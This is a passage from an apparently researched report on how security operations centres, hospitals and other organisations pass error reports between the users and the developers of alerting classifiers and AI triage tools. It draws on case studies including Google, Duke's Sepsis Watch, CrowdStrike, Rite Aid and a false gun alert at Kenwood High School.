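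Many interviewees wanted the model to give reasons and sources so that they could check its conclusions. One security engineer objected that a model can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, which might make people trust the error more. Most interviewees also thought that models should risk false positives rather than missed attacks, and that people should make the final check. This would catch more attacks at first, but also produce more of the false alarms that lead analysts to stop checking.

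The two fears come from studies of different people using different tools, so the shift from one to the other does not show that individual practitioners changed their minds. Thurner and colleagues recruited only people who had used language models. They also presented over-reliance, defined as a loss of necessary human oversight, as one of the five risks, which may have made it more prominent. The ratings show what practitioners feared, but do not measure how often a SOC's analysts accept a wrong verdict.

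### The 2026 SANS survey

A larger survey found that both use of AI and complaints about it were growing. The SANS Institute, which trains and certifies security professionals, surveyed 536 practitioners worldwide and 57 senior security leaders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, 78% of organisations actively used AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% in 2025. The share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detected or responded to threats rose from 45% to 63%. Trust in AI's decisions, named by 40%, replaced technical integration as the biggest obstacle to adoption.

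Complaints could have risen without the tools getting worse, since more people had used them and could report problems. The complaints included both false positives and difficulty recognising new threats. The survey's author, Matt Bromiley, says in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an alert is real. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises so do the risks* reports that only 27% of respondents called their use of AI mature, and one respondent compared AI to a "digital intern" whose work they checked.

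Fourteen companies sponsored the survey, including Microsoft, Google and other sellers of security products. Its results are also self-reported and can depend on who answers. For example, half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, but only 36% of practitioners said the same. The SANS Institute suggests that some programmes may exist mainly on paper, or that the two groups mean different things by "formal".

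Two-thirds of practitioners said that AI had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said that it had done so more than 20 times. They could count only the times they noticed, so an analyst who checks every verdict may report more errors than one who checks none.

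## Separate, embedded and combined teams within one organisation

When an analyst notices an error, the next step depends on how the organisation has arranged its teams. In some SOCs the analyst files a ticket with another department and waits. In others the analyst can talk to a developer at the next desk, or edit the rule directly.

### One false alarm in five designs

Suppose a company installs new backup software on a Monday, and a detector for data theft raises 30 false alarms about it every day. Each alarm takes ten minutes to check, so analysts lose five hours a day until someone adds an exception. The times in this table are invented, but they show how each extra handover adds to the loss:

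| Design | Who sees the false alarms | Who can fix the detector | Working days until the fix | Analysts' time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams linked by tickets | Analysts | A developer, on reaching the ticket | 10 | 50 hours |
| Separate teams with a liaison | Analysts, who tell the liaison at a weekly meeting | A developer, after the liaison explains the problem | 5 | 25 hours |
| Rotation | Analysts, and any developer on a temporary posting with them | The posted developer, if that person knows the detector | 2 | 10 hours |
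| Developers embedded with operators | Analysts, with developers in the same room | The developer in the room | 1 | 5 hours |
| Developers who triage their own alerts | The developers | The same people | Less than 1 | Under 5 hours |

A liaison can translate between the teams, but feedback stops when that person is away. Rotation gives developers experience of working the queue, although that experience goes out of date after they return to development. An embedded developer hears about problems that nobody would bother to put in a ticket, but may also spend the day on small requests.

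None of the five designs helps when the detector misses a real theft, because nobody gets an alert about it. A team that only has its developers work more closely with the alert queue may therefore get fewer false alarms without catching more attacks.

### MITRE's advice on engineering

In *Ten Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center*, an earlier MITRE guide, Zimmerman (2014) advises organisations to keep a SOC's engineers and analysts under one management. He warns that under separate management the two groups come to distrust each other, because they know much of the same technology but have different priorities. He also says that engineers who do not work among analysts never fully understand what the analysts need, however detailed the written requirements. Analysts also need changes within days or weeks, and a formal engineering project may take months.

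Some organisations separate the groups to keep changes to their systems under control. Zimmerman rejects this argument because a SOC can run its own change control and code review. If an organisation separates them anyway, he recommends that the group outside the SOC have no other job, that its managers stay in constant contact with the SOC's managers, and that it remain answerable to the SOC through policy or a contract. The federal SOC in Korff's anecdote could not have met the requirement for constant contact, because its two teams were forbidden to talk.

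Zimmerman argues that sharing a manager is usually not enough and that the groups should also work in the same place. He warns that collaboration can suffer even if they only move to different rooms in one building. He wrote this in 2014, and teams that now work remotely may have found substitutes for a shared room.

Zimmerman also suggests ways to mix the roles. A small SOC can set up an "advanced capabilities" team that writes custom detection rules and studies malware, and rotate Tier 2 analysts through it. A large SOC can rotate staff into engineering posts and let analysts approach any other section without going through layers of management.

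Zimmerman's advice draws on ten years of work with SOCs, and the passages on team structure contain no measurements. Much of his advice concerns sensors and other infrastructure, so it applies to classifiers only in part. He later co-wrote the 2022 guide, which recommends in its summary that SOCs choose a structure that fits their organisation. As an example of collaboration, MITRE suggests that incident responders and threat-intelligence staff create a new detection together.

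For teams that have to remain separate, Korff suggests reserving seats in the SOC for the detection team, or rotating its members through if there are too few seats. The SOC can also measure the time analysts waste on dead ends, trace it to root causes, and reward both teams when they reduce it. If the teams have different managers, Korff would judge the detection manager by how enthusiastically the SOC's manager supports her.

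That last incentive could backfire. A SOC manager with an overworked team may be most enthusiastic about a detection team that switches detectors off. The 2022 MITRE guide warns that poorly chosen measures can encourage harmful practices, and recommends balancing them with quality checks. Here, the obvious check would be the share of planted attacks that the detectors catch.

### Google's combined team

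*How Google Does It* (Chuvakin and Nguyen, 2025) describes a team in which the people who write detections also respond to the alerts. The team protects the systems of a company with more than 180,000 employees. It reasons that someone who did not build an alert has little reason to care if it goes off at 3:00 in the morning. Chuvakin and Nguyen argue that when other organisations separate the two jobs, the people who write detections do not have to deal with the noisy alerts, so they have less incentive to improve them.

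Google's engineers also model threats, obtain logs, automate analysis and respond to incidents. Another company might divide this work among two to four roles. All of the engineers must be able to read and write code. Before building a detection, they ask the people in charge of the system they want to protect how it works and which attacks matter. These conversations give them some of the local knowledge that even a detection engineer who reads every alert may lack.

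Chronicle's *How Google Detects and Responds to Threats Across Its Network* reports that staff spend 40% of their time on operations, 40% on engineering and 20% on other projects. Once a week, the team reviews all the cases it has handled and considers whether they show a need for training, computing resources or software changes.

These are self-reports, since Nguyen leads the team and Chronicle is Google's own security business. Google says it has cut the time it takes to detect an attacker to hours, compared with an industry average of weeks, but it gives no figures from before and after combining the roles. The faster detection could also come from Google's unusually complete inventory of its machines, its automated searches, which generate about 97% of the events that staff examine, or the skill of the people it can afford to hire.

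A smaller SOC would find it hard to split its analysts' time this way. The eight analysts in the earlier staffing example could investigate 160 alerts a day. If they spent only 40% of their time on operations, they could investigate 64. Keeping up with 160 alerts would take 20 people, unless the engineering work reduced the number of alerts or the time each one took. If it cut both by 40%, there would be 96 alerts a day, each taking 60% as long, and the eight analysts could handle about 107.

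When the same people do both operations and development, either job can crowd out the other unless time is protected for each. In DShield's *SOC Resources for System Management*, a practitioner whose group shares out responsibility for its products describes slipping into an "engineering mode", in which deploying, patching and scripting take up a lot of time. In other weeks, the queue may be so long that nobody writes code.

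Google's 3:00 a.m. rule also gives developers a strong reason to fix detectors that wake them with false alarms, but not detectors that miss attacks, because a missed attack sets off no alert. *Ruling the Unruly* found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour, which designers believe catch more variants, also caused significantly more work. A developer could be woken less often by replacing such a rule with a narrower one, even if it missed more attacks. Google stress-tests its detections, which may limit this problem, but Chuvakin and Nguyen do not say whether the people who test the detections are independent of those who write them.

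### Reasons to keep the teams apart

One argument for separating the teams is that it protects against this temptation. If analysts have to ask another team to silence a detector, the request goes to someone who does not have to work through the queue and who may notice that the proposed exception would also hide an attack. The delay that makes tickets frustrating allows time for this check, although a developer with a hundred open tickets may approve the request without reading it closely.

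Some work also calls for specialists. An analyst who handles 20 alerts a day has little time to learn how to calibrate a classifier or build an adequate test set. A large organisation may also have dozens of analyst teams sharing one model. If each team changed its own copy, one team's corrections would not reach the others. A central group can maintain the shared model and leave local exceptions to the teams that understand them.

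Secrecy is harder to design around, because a detection may rely on confidential information about an attacker, and showing analysts exactly what triggers it could reveal the source. This is a reason to limit what developers tell analysts, but analysts could still report that an alert was benign and attach the evidence. Developers could reply, without disclosing the rule, that they had fixed the fault or that they knew about it and wanted to keep the detector.

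Developers also have blind spots about their own work. Canale's detectors, for instance, caught far fewer attacks of the kinds he wrote after tuning them. Analysts who work beside the developer every day may come to share the developer's assumptions, so a combined team especially needs a tester from outside the team.

### What US bank supervisors now say about independence

Banks have long had their models checked independently, and US supervisors set out principles for these checks in 2011. According to *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison by Management Solutions, a consultancy that sells services in this field, the 2011 guidance strongly emphasised that a model's validators should be independent of its developers and users. It covered reporting lines and incentives as well as the review itself.

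Three federal agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

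Under the new text, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, and no longer on how the bank organises its risk management. The text also states that users can improve a model by contributing practical knowledge during development. A SOC manager who cites bank rules as proof that validators need their own department is relying on the older version.

Independence is still expected, however. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge", in which objective experts analyse a model critically and bring about changes. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing in the organisation to have influence. A junior analyst who reviews a detector written by the head of the SOC may have the expertise but lacks the independence and standing. A senior engineer from another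 team could have all three without belonging to a validation department.

Even at a large bank, the guidance would cover only some of a SOC's tools. It excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so most handwritten detection rules fall outside it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, including the language-model agents that triage alerts. It could cover a trained classifier that turns network data into a probability. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Management Solutions notes that banks should meanwhile apply their broader risk controls to tools outside the guidance.

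### Daily contact with outside tests

A SOC can have developers and analysts work together while someone else tests the result. For example, an embedded developer might respond to the false alarms about backups on Monday afternoon by exempting the backup server from the data-theft detector for a week. The analysts would get their five hours a day back almost at once. If a tester from another team copied harmless files from the backup server to an outside address on Wednesday and no alert appeared, the developer would narrow the exemption to transfers between the server and the company's own storage. The tester would then approve it as permanent.

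The bank guidance allows a similar compromise. Management Solutions reports that a bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation is complete, as long as the bank tells the people affected about the model's limitations and applies controls such as closer monitoring. The expiry date is one such control in a SOC.

The division of work could look like this:

| Decision or task | Who does it | Why |
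|---|---|---|
| Report an error and explain the local circumstances | Analysts | They have investigated the case |
| Make a temporary fix | The embedded developer | A delay costs analysts time every day |
| Choose attacks for testing and keep the test data | Someone outside the team | The developer cannot tune the detector to the test |
| Review a random sample of closed alerts | Analysts who did not handle them and cannot see the verdict | They are less likely to repeat the first decision |
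| Approve a permanent exception | A reviewer who does not work in that queue | The reviewer gains nothing from a quieter queue |
| Decide how many missed attacks to tolerate | The SOC's manager | The choice depends on cost and staffing |

MITRE lists red teaming and purple teaming among the ways to test and improve detection. In a purple-team exercise, attackers and defenders work through an attack together, so a developer can see at which step the detector failed and repair it during the exercise. But the defenders know what is coming, so the exercise is a poor measure of how they would perform on an ordinary day. An unannounced red-team test measures this better, but teams learn from it more slowly. A SOC could use unannounced tests to find gaps in detection, then work on fixing them in joint exercises.

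Many SOCs are too small for a permanent group of testers. In a team of six, two developers could test each other's detectors, and an outside specialist could run a few attacks once a year. Colleagues who depend on each other's approval may be lenient, so the team should record how often reviewers reject exceptions. If they have rejected none of the last hundred, the review may have become a formality.

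### Can analysts build detections?

Combining the roles works only if the same people can do both jobs. Zimmerman considers a strong background in programming and system administration a prerequisite for an effective analyst, so a good SOC would already have people who could build its tools. Korff, however, thought many analysts lacked the experience to guide detection.

The workshop study by Teuwen and colleagues tested how well relative beginners write rules. Its 60 participants submitted 3,146 valid rules in five two-hour sessions. Most were master's students in cybersecurity, with experience similar to that of junior SOC hires. All had received training based on the material a commercial SOC uses for its own analysts.

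Participants could test their rules on a few visible samples, and knew that the researchers would later run the rules on hidden recordings, most of them newer or more complicated. One attack tricked a web server into displaying a page that lists its software and settings. A simple rule checked the request for the page's usual name, so it raised false alarms when the attack failed and missed attackers who disguised the address. A better rule checked the server's reply for the page's title, which showed that the attack had worked. Across all the tests, the simple rule had an F1 score of 0.56 and the better one had a perfect 1.

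The participants' average results were:

| Attack | Precision | Recall | Minutes to pass the visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up exercise | 1.00 | 0.98 | 7 |
| Server reveals its settings | 0.88 | 0.51 | 11 |
| Download of malware from a spam email | 0.96 | 0.37 | 21 |
| Malware that lets an attacker control a machine | 0.94 | 0.52 | 16 |

Participants needed only 11 to 21 minutes on average to write a rule that seemed to work, but their rules missed about half or more of the malicious recordings in the three main exercises. The precision figures may be too high, because the researchers gave a precision of 1 to any rule that raised no alerts.

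Experience made little difference. Participants' scores on a test of relevant knowledge did not significantly predict the quality of their rules or how quickly they passed the visible tests. Three experts from the commercial SOC achieved an average recall of 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the participants. Professionally maintained public rules were not consistently better either. They reached 0.67 for the remote-control malware but only 0.25 for the spam download, which was below the participants' average.

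Experience may still help, despite these results. Few of the participants had worked as detection engineers, so the study mostly compared beginners with other beginners. Three experts are also too few for a precise comparison. If experts vary as much as the participants did, a rough calculation puts their true average recall between about 0.4 and 0.9. The workshop did not test whether experienced engineers are better at choosing which attacks to look for or at maintaining thousands of rules.

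A randomly chosen group of participants received extra instruction in how to design good rules. They made slightly fewer design mistakes, but their rules were no better at separating malicious from benign traffic. About half of all participants kept changing a rule after it had passed the visible tests, and their changes did not consistently improve its results on the hidden tests. Some changes made the results worse, and the participants could not tell which ones without new examples.

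A SOC that wants its analysts to write detections should therefore invest at least as much in test data as in training. Unlike the students, analysts see the organisation's real traffic and can save new examples every day, though the study did not measure how much this helps. Someone other than the analysts writing the detections should keep back some of the examples for hidden tests.

### Nurses and developers at Duke

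In two documented cases, hospital operators helped to build or repair the tools that alert them. At Duke University's health system in North Carolina, leaders assembled a team of statisticians, data scientists, data engineers and clinicians in 2016 to improve the detection and treatment of sepsis. The team trained a model called Sepsis Watch on more than 32 million data points from Duke's records and introduced it in an emergency department in November 2018 (Sendak et al., 2020, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*).

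Frontline staff helped to design the model, the application and how people would use it. Rapid-response nurses monitor patients' risk on a screen. When a patient appears to be at high risk, a nurse telephones the doctor in the emergency department, and the two discuss what to do. Unlike an automatic message on the doctor's screen, the call lets the nurse add context to the score and lets the doctor raise objections with someone who can pass them on.

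*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes how this worked in practice. The nurses had to do more than read out a score, because they were calling busy doctors about patients whom only the doctors had examined. They learned to look through a patient's chart before calling, and to choose their moment and their words so that the doctor would listen. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", because a new tool disrupts existing routines and someone has to get them working again.

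A liaison or an embedded developer in a SOC would probably have similar work to do, and a manager who counts only closed tickets or finished rules would not see it. The Duke case also suggests that operators can shape a classifier without writing code, by deciding who receives its output and what happens next.

The two publications are better evidence of how people built and used Sepsis Watch than of whether combining the roles improved it. Sendak and colleagues include people who developed the tool, and Elish has also published with some of them. Duke did not build a second version with a separate team, so nobody knows how one would have performed.

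### Repairing alerts at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ran a temporary programme, Clickbusters, that invited clinicians to work with informatics staff on the alerts that appear in electronic patient records. It had two rounds, each lasting three months. Participants received training and followed a ten-step process for reviewing an alert, with some game elements to keep them interested. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

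| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Alerts in use before the programme | 419 |
| Times these alerts appeared each week | 488,425 |
| Of which interrupted the clinician's work | 42,982 |
| Alerts reviewed in detail | 84 |
| Reduction in weekly appearances | More than 70,000, or about 15% |

The participants reviewed a fifth of the alerts. They examined each one in detail with clinicians who knew when it was useful, rather than simply disabling it as a SOC might disable a noisy rule. The programme also involved more users in evaluating and improving alerts.

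A 15% reduction in how often alerts appeared is not the same as a 15% improvement, because some of the alerts that disappeared may have been useful and the count does not measure usefulness. The comparison also covers only two periods at a single medical center, so other changes there could have affected the numbers. To find out whether the repairs made the alerts better, the hospital would need to know how often clinicians should have received a warning and did not.

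Still, a SOC could copy this design without reorganising its departments. Analysts and detection engineers could spend three months reviewing the rules that cause the most work, then return to their ordinary jobs. A few rules usually produce most of the alerts, so the group might achieve a lot in that time. They would have to repeat the review, since attackers change their methods and companies install new backup software.

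### Earlier research on machine-learning teams

These problems predate language-model agents and also occur outside security. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about projects that combined machine learning with ordinary software. Collaboration tended to break down when teams were setting requirements, obtaining training data, and fitting the finished model into a product.

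The breakdowns resemble those in SOCs. A data scientist told only that a model should be "accurate" does not know which errors the users can tolerate, just as the developer of a security classifier may not know how much harm a missed attack would do. Someone who receives data from another team may not know how people labelled it. A model that does well in its developer's tests can still fail in the product if nobody is responsible for testing the two together.

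Nahar and colleagues recommend that organisations involve data scientists early, when negotiating requirements, and write down what each side expects of the other. The interviews mostly concern data scientists and software engineers, who are both developers in the sense used in this report, so they provide less evidence about the people who act on a model's output. The interviews also predate the language-model tools that SOCs now use, some of which analysts can change by rewriting a few sentences of instructions, as analysts did at the South Florida SOC.

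### A comparison that nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to directly compare separate and combined teams, in SOCs or in hospitals. Google and Duke describe combined teams, Zimmerman argues from experience, and the workshop tested individuals. Comparing one SOC with separate teams to another with a combined team would not show which arrangement works better, because the second might also have better staff, more money or fewer attacks.

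A large SOC could run a fairer test on itself. Suppose it has 40 detectors that a separate team maintains. Every two months, it could pick ten at random and give them to developers who also triage the alerts from those detectors, until all 40 had moved. At each stage, it could compare the detectors that had moved with those still waiting. Analysts would have to record how long each false alarm took to fix, and a red team would run the same kinds of attack against both groups without knowing which detectors had moved.

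The SOC should decide beforehand how much recall it would give up for faster fixes. The combined team might repair false alarms in one day instead of ten but catch only 70% of the planted attacks, compared with 80% for the separate team. The analysts would probably still prefer the combined team, because they would see the extra missed attacks only in the red team's records.

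## When the developer is another company

A SOC manager can move the organisation's own developers closer to its analysts, but not a vendor's developers. A customer can report an error, but the vendor decides whether to fix it, and may have hundreds of other customers to consider.

### What each side can see

The best evidence of an error is often data that the customer does not want to share. A wrongly flagged email may contain a patient's test results, and a sample of network traffic may contain passwords. If the customer sends only a description, the developer may be unable to reproduce the error.

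Masking the sensitive parts can help, but careless masking may remove the pattern the classifier reacted to. In the chemistry department's scan, one machine contacted hundreds of others. If the customer replaced every address with the same placeholder, the developer could not see the scan. Replacing each address with its own code name would hide the addresses and preserve the pattern.

Customers also judge alerts by different standards. Suppose a vendor pools two customers' verdicts on alerts about a program for controlling computers remotely. One customer bans the program, and its analysts label 90 of 100 such alerts malicious. The other uses it for technical support, and its analysts label 20 of 1,000 malicious. In the pooled data, 110 of 1,100 alerts, or 10%, are labeled malicious. A model that isn't given the customer's identity will learn this 10% rate, although the two customers' own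 rates are 90% and 2%. If the model closes alerts with a probability below 20%, the customer with the ban will stop seeing these alerts.

The vendor and the customer may also define the target differently, as Epic and the University of Michigan did with sepsis. And each has only part of the error record:

| Information | Vendor | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on alerts | Only those that customers send | Its own |
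| Attacks discovered later | Only those that customers report | Its own |
| Errors at other organisations | Some | Usually none |
| Changes between versions | All | Only those the vendor announces |

An error that happens once at each of 50 customers may look like bad luck to each of them. The vendor could recognise a pattern, but only if enough customers report the error.

### How many SOCs use AI tools as supplied

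Many SOCs do not adapt their AI tools. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reported that 42% of SOCs used AI and machine-learning tools "out of the box", without customising them. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reported that 38% used vendors' products without customisation, 31% customised existing tools, and 20% built their own.

The fall from 42% to 38% may be due to chance. The 2026 survey had 444 respondents, but only about 150 completed its second part, and Crowley does not say how many answered this question. Even with 444 answers in both years, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about six points.

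The figures also do not show how much feedback vendors receive. A SOC may report a tool's errors without changing its settings, or customise the tool without ever telling the vendor what it changed. A more worrying result for feedback is that 79% of respondents to the 2026 survey used AI, but only 36% had made it a defined part of their SOC's operations. Analysts who use a tool on their own initiative probably have no agreed place to record its mistakes.

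In 2025, two of the three kinds of AI tool in the survey ranked at the bottom for satisfaction. Crowley partly blamed organisations for introducing AI tools without clear ownership. A tool without an owner also has nobody to collect complaints and send them to the vendor.

### Portals, local tuning and managed services

Customers can correct a vendor's classifier through a submission portal, by tuning their own copy, or through the analysts of a managed detection and response (MDR) service:

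| | Submission portal | Local tuning | MDR service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer does | Uploads a misclassified file or email | Adds an exception or changes a setting | Tells the provider's analysts about local circumstances |
| Who benefits | Possibly every customer, after an update | That customer only | That customer, and others if the provider retrains its model |
| What the developer may never learn | Errors that nobody bothered to upload | Why the customer made the change | Local facts that nobody passed on |

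A portal gives the developer a real example to test, but people mostly upload the errors that annoy them. Local tuning is faster and keeps sensitive data inside the organisation, but it can hide a widespread fault from the vendor. If 300 of a vendor's 1,000 customers add the same exception, the detector probably needs a repair. The vendor could discover this by collecting only the number of customers who changed each detector. With this count, the vendor of the SMB1 rule would soon have known that many networks still used SMB1 for ordinary work.

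An MDR provider's analysts see similar attacks on many customers, but they still depend on those customers for local knowledge.

The two companies also have different incentives. An MDR provider that charges a fixed fee saves its analysts' time whenever its model closes an alert, but if that alert was a real attack, the customer suffers most of the damage. Customers therefore have good reason to ask how the provider checks closed alerts.

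### CrowdStrike's account of its own feedback

CrowdStrike sells both security software and an MDR service. The company says in *From Data to Deployment* (2022) that its analysts, researchers and data scientists work together to identify possible false positives and queue them for a new set of training data. Software looks for conflicting labels, and experts review the data to remove mistakes. The company says it also uses customer feedback.

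In a later post on its "human-AI feedback loop", CrowdStrike claims that every triage decision, escalation and response by its MDR analysts helps train its AI agents. According to the company, the analysts' notes record their decisions and the reasons for them. The analysts also score the decisions that its triage agent, Charlotte AI, makes during real intrusions. If this works as described, CrowdStrike's developers receive the reasons that a closure code leaves out.

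CrowdStrike reports that Charlotte AI has a triage accuracy of 98%, but a footnote defines this as agreement with the company's own MDR analysts, so the figure has the same weaknesses as Stellar Cyber's 99.7%.

CrowdStrike describes a cycle in which the agent handles simple cases, analysts spend more time on valuable ones, and their work produces more labels for the next round of training. Those labels would increasingly come from cases the agent had not closed, and CrowdStrike does not say in the post whether it also checks a random sample of the cases the agent closed.

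CrowdStrike cites MITRE's 2025 product evaluations as independent confirmation, saying it achieved 100% detection with no false positives. These evaluations test products against staged attacks and do not measure whether analysts' decisions improved the triage agent.

AACT is stronger evidence that this arrangement can work, because Turcotte and colleagues published their method and an estimated miss rate from Sophos's live SOC. But they built the system themselves, so this evidence is not independent either.

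CyberSensus' *AI in the SOC Is Everywhere* summarises a report from SOC-CMM, which publishes a model for assessing SOCs. In the report, in-house, provider-run and hybrid SOCs rated the value of AI almost identically. If the tools were much better when analysts and developers worked for the same company, provider-run SOCs might have rated them higher. But these are opinions reported second-hand, and some providers may buy their AI tools from other vendors.

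### Rite Aid's false matches

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid bought facial recognition from two vendors in succession. Cameras in some stores compared shoppers' faces with a watchlist of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. If the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, sued the company in December 2023. The FTC (2023) alleged that the software had produced thousands of false matches. According to its complaint, employees acting on such matches followed shoppers, told them to leave, searched them or called the police, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the allegations.

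According to the complaint, employees had little basis for judging whether an alert was correct. The software gave each match a confidence score, but the alerts generally left it out. They showed the two photographs and an instruction, most often to approach the person and ask them to leave. Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, and the company rarely checked whether employees had received it. The training materials mentioned false matches briefly or not at all, and nobody taught employees how to compare faces.

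The vendors' warnings did not make up for this. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. The second vendor's alerts described each match as "probable" and advised discretion, which left the decision to employees without helping them make it. Rite Aid did not ask either vendor for test results or measure false matches during its own pilot.

Even so, the vendors and Rite Aid told each other about problems. The first vendor warned Rite Aid that a watchlist entry was not useful without a good photograph. A Rite Aid employee told a vendor that most of the camera images were inadequate, and an executive reported that one new photograph had caused dozens of false alerts on the day someone uploaded it. Yet Rite Aid continued to use poor photographs and kept watchlist entries that had produced many false matches. More reports to the vendor would not have solved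 this, because Rite Aid controlled the watchlist.

The company also had no reliable count of its errors. The first vendor's software could not record what happened after an alert. The second vendor's software let employees mark a "Bad Match", and Rite Aid's policy required them to record an outcome for every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts.

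With so many gaps, even careful labels would be nearly useless for estimating the error rate. Suppose that, of the alerts they recorded, employees marked half as false. The share of all alerts that were false could then be anywhere from about 17%, if every unrecorded alert was correct, to 83%, if every unrecorded alert was false.

Employees at each store saw only a small part of the problem. In one five-day period, a single watchlist entry produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Each store received about seven on average, or between one and two a day, which employees might have taken for occasional mistakes. But the stores were in cities from New York to Los Angeles, so anyone looking at the combined records would have known that most of the alerts were wrong.

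Another entry, from a store in the Bronx, produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and marked all of those as bad matches. Software could have caught this entry without any labels by checking whether the same "person" had appeared on both coasts within 24 hours, which happened at least four times.

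A federal court entered the FTC's settlement with Rite Aid, the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, on 26 February 2024. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for five years and must delete the photographs and videos, along with any models or algorithms derived from them.

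Rite Aid must set up a monitoring programme before using any other automated biometric system for security, such as one that recognises people by physical traits. The programme must identify and address risks of physical, financial or reputational harm to consumers, according to The HIPAA Journal. Rite Aid must also stop using a system if it cannot control those risks, according to the FTC. The company could hardly meet these requirements without better records of false matches and their consequences. These duties fall on Rite Aid, since the FTC did not sue the vendors.

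### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a 16-year-old student and handcuffed him. He had been holding a bag of Doritos at Kenwood High School. Software from the company Omnilert had flagged him while searching images from the school system's cameras for guns.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The software sent the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, three people had reviewed and cancelled it: the school system's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers, and a state school-safety facilitator working with the county police. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes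 after the cancellation.

The principal received the message cancelling the alert but noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The Baltimore Banner reports that, according to Maryland's Inspector General for Education, the principal had opened a link in a text message and enlarged the image, and someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation.

Five people in the school system and ten in the police department received the alert. The school system says staff other than the reviewers get these messages only "for awareness purposes". But people naturally act on a message about a possible gunman, particularly if they do not know that someone else is reviewing it. The school system's account of the rules also changed. The Baltimore Banner reported at the time that a spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then issued a clarification. The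 school system now says administrators with concerns should contact its central safety or school directors.

Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said that the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). School officials also said it had worked as intended. This makes sense if the system includes the reviewers, who cancelled the alert within two minutes. Whether anything went wrong depends on what counts as an error:

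| Definition of an error | Was there one at Kenwood? |
|---|---|
| The software flags someone who has no gun | Yes |
| The reviewers approve a false alert | No |
| Police confront an unarmed student because of an alert | Yes |

A vendor and a school that use only the middle definition will find nothing to fix. They should count errors under all three definitions, because each kind of error has a different cause and different people who can prevent it.

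Omnilert and the Inspector General also disagreed about why the software flagged the student. Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* quotes an Omnilert spokesperson, who blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student held it. The Inspector General concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, not the bag. Omnilert's developers may need more training images of shiny packaging in poor light if the company is right, or of hands holding harmless objects if the Inspector General is right. The Inspector General also found no racial bias, which the student's family disputes.

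False alerts were common. The school system had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The other alerts could help Omnilert improve its classifier if the school system recorded why reviewers cancelled them. But the alerts contain images taken in schools, many presumably of children, so the school system would first have to decide what the company may keep and use.

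The Inspector General recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, view them in Omnilert's app rather than by text message, and train senior school staff and police twice a year. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds that, according to the report, the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. A cancellation therefore has to reach everyone who received the alert or acted on it, including a police precinct that heard about it by phone.

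These measures might have prevented the police response, but they would not have made the software less likely to flag the student. Neither news report mentions a recommendation to change the classifier or to send cancelled alerts back to Omnilert.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act (2024) will legally require some feedback between vendors and customers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A security vendor would normally be a "provider" under the Act, meaning the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and its customer a "deployer", meaning the organisation that uses it.

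Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system and, where relevant, to inform the provider about how it performs. If a deployer has reason to believe the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would help a developer reconstruct a reported error.

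Article 72 requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data that deployers may supply. But the Act does not entitle the provider to all the data it might want. Police forces, for example, do not have to share sensitive operational data.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. False alarms that only waste analysts' time would not qualify, however many there are. Feedback about ordinary errors would depend on Articles 26 and 72, which do not set a form for reports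 or a deadline for fixing a false alarm.

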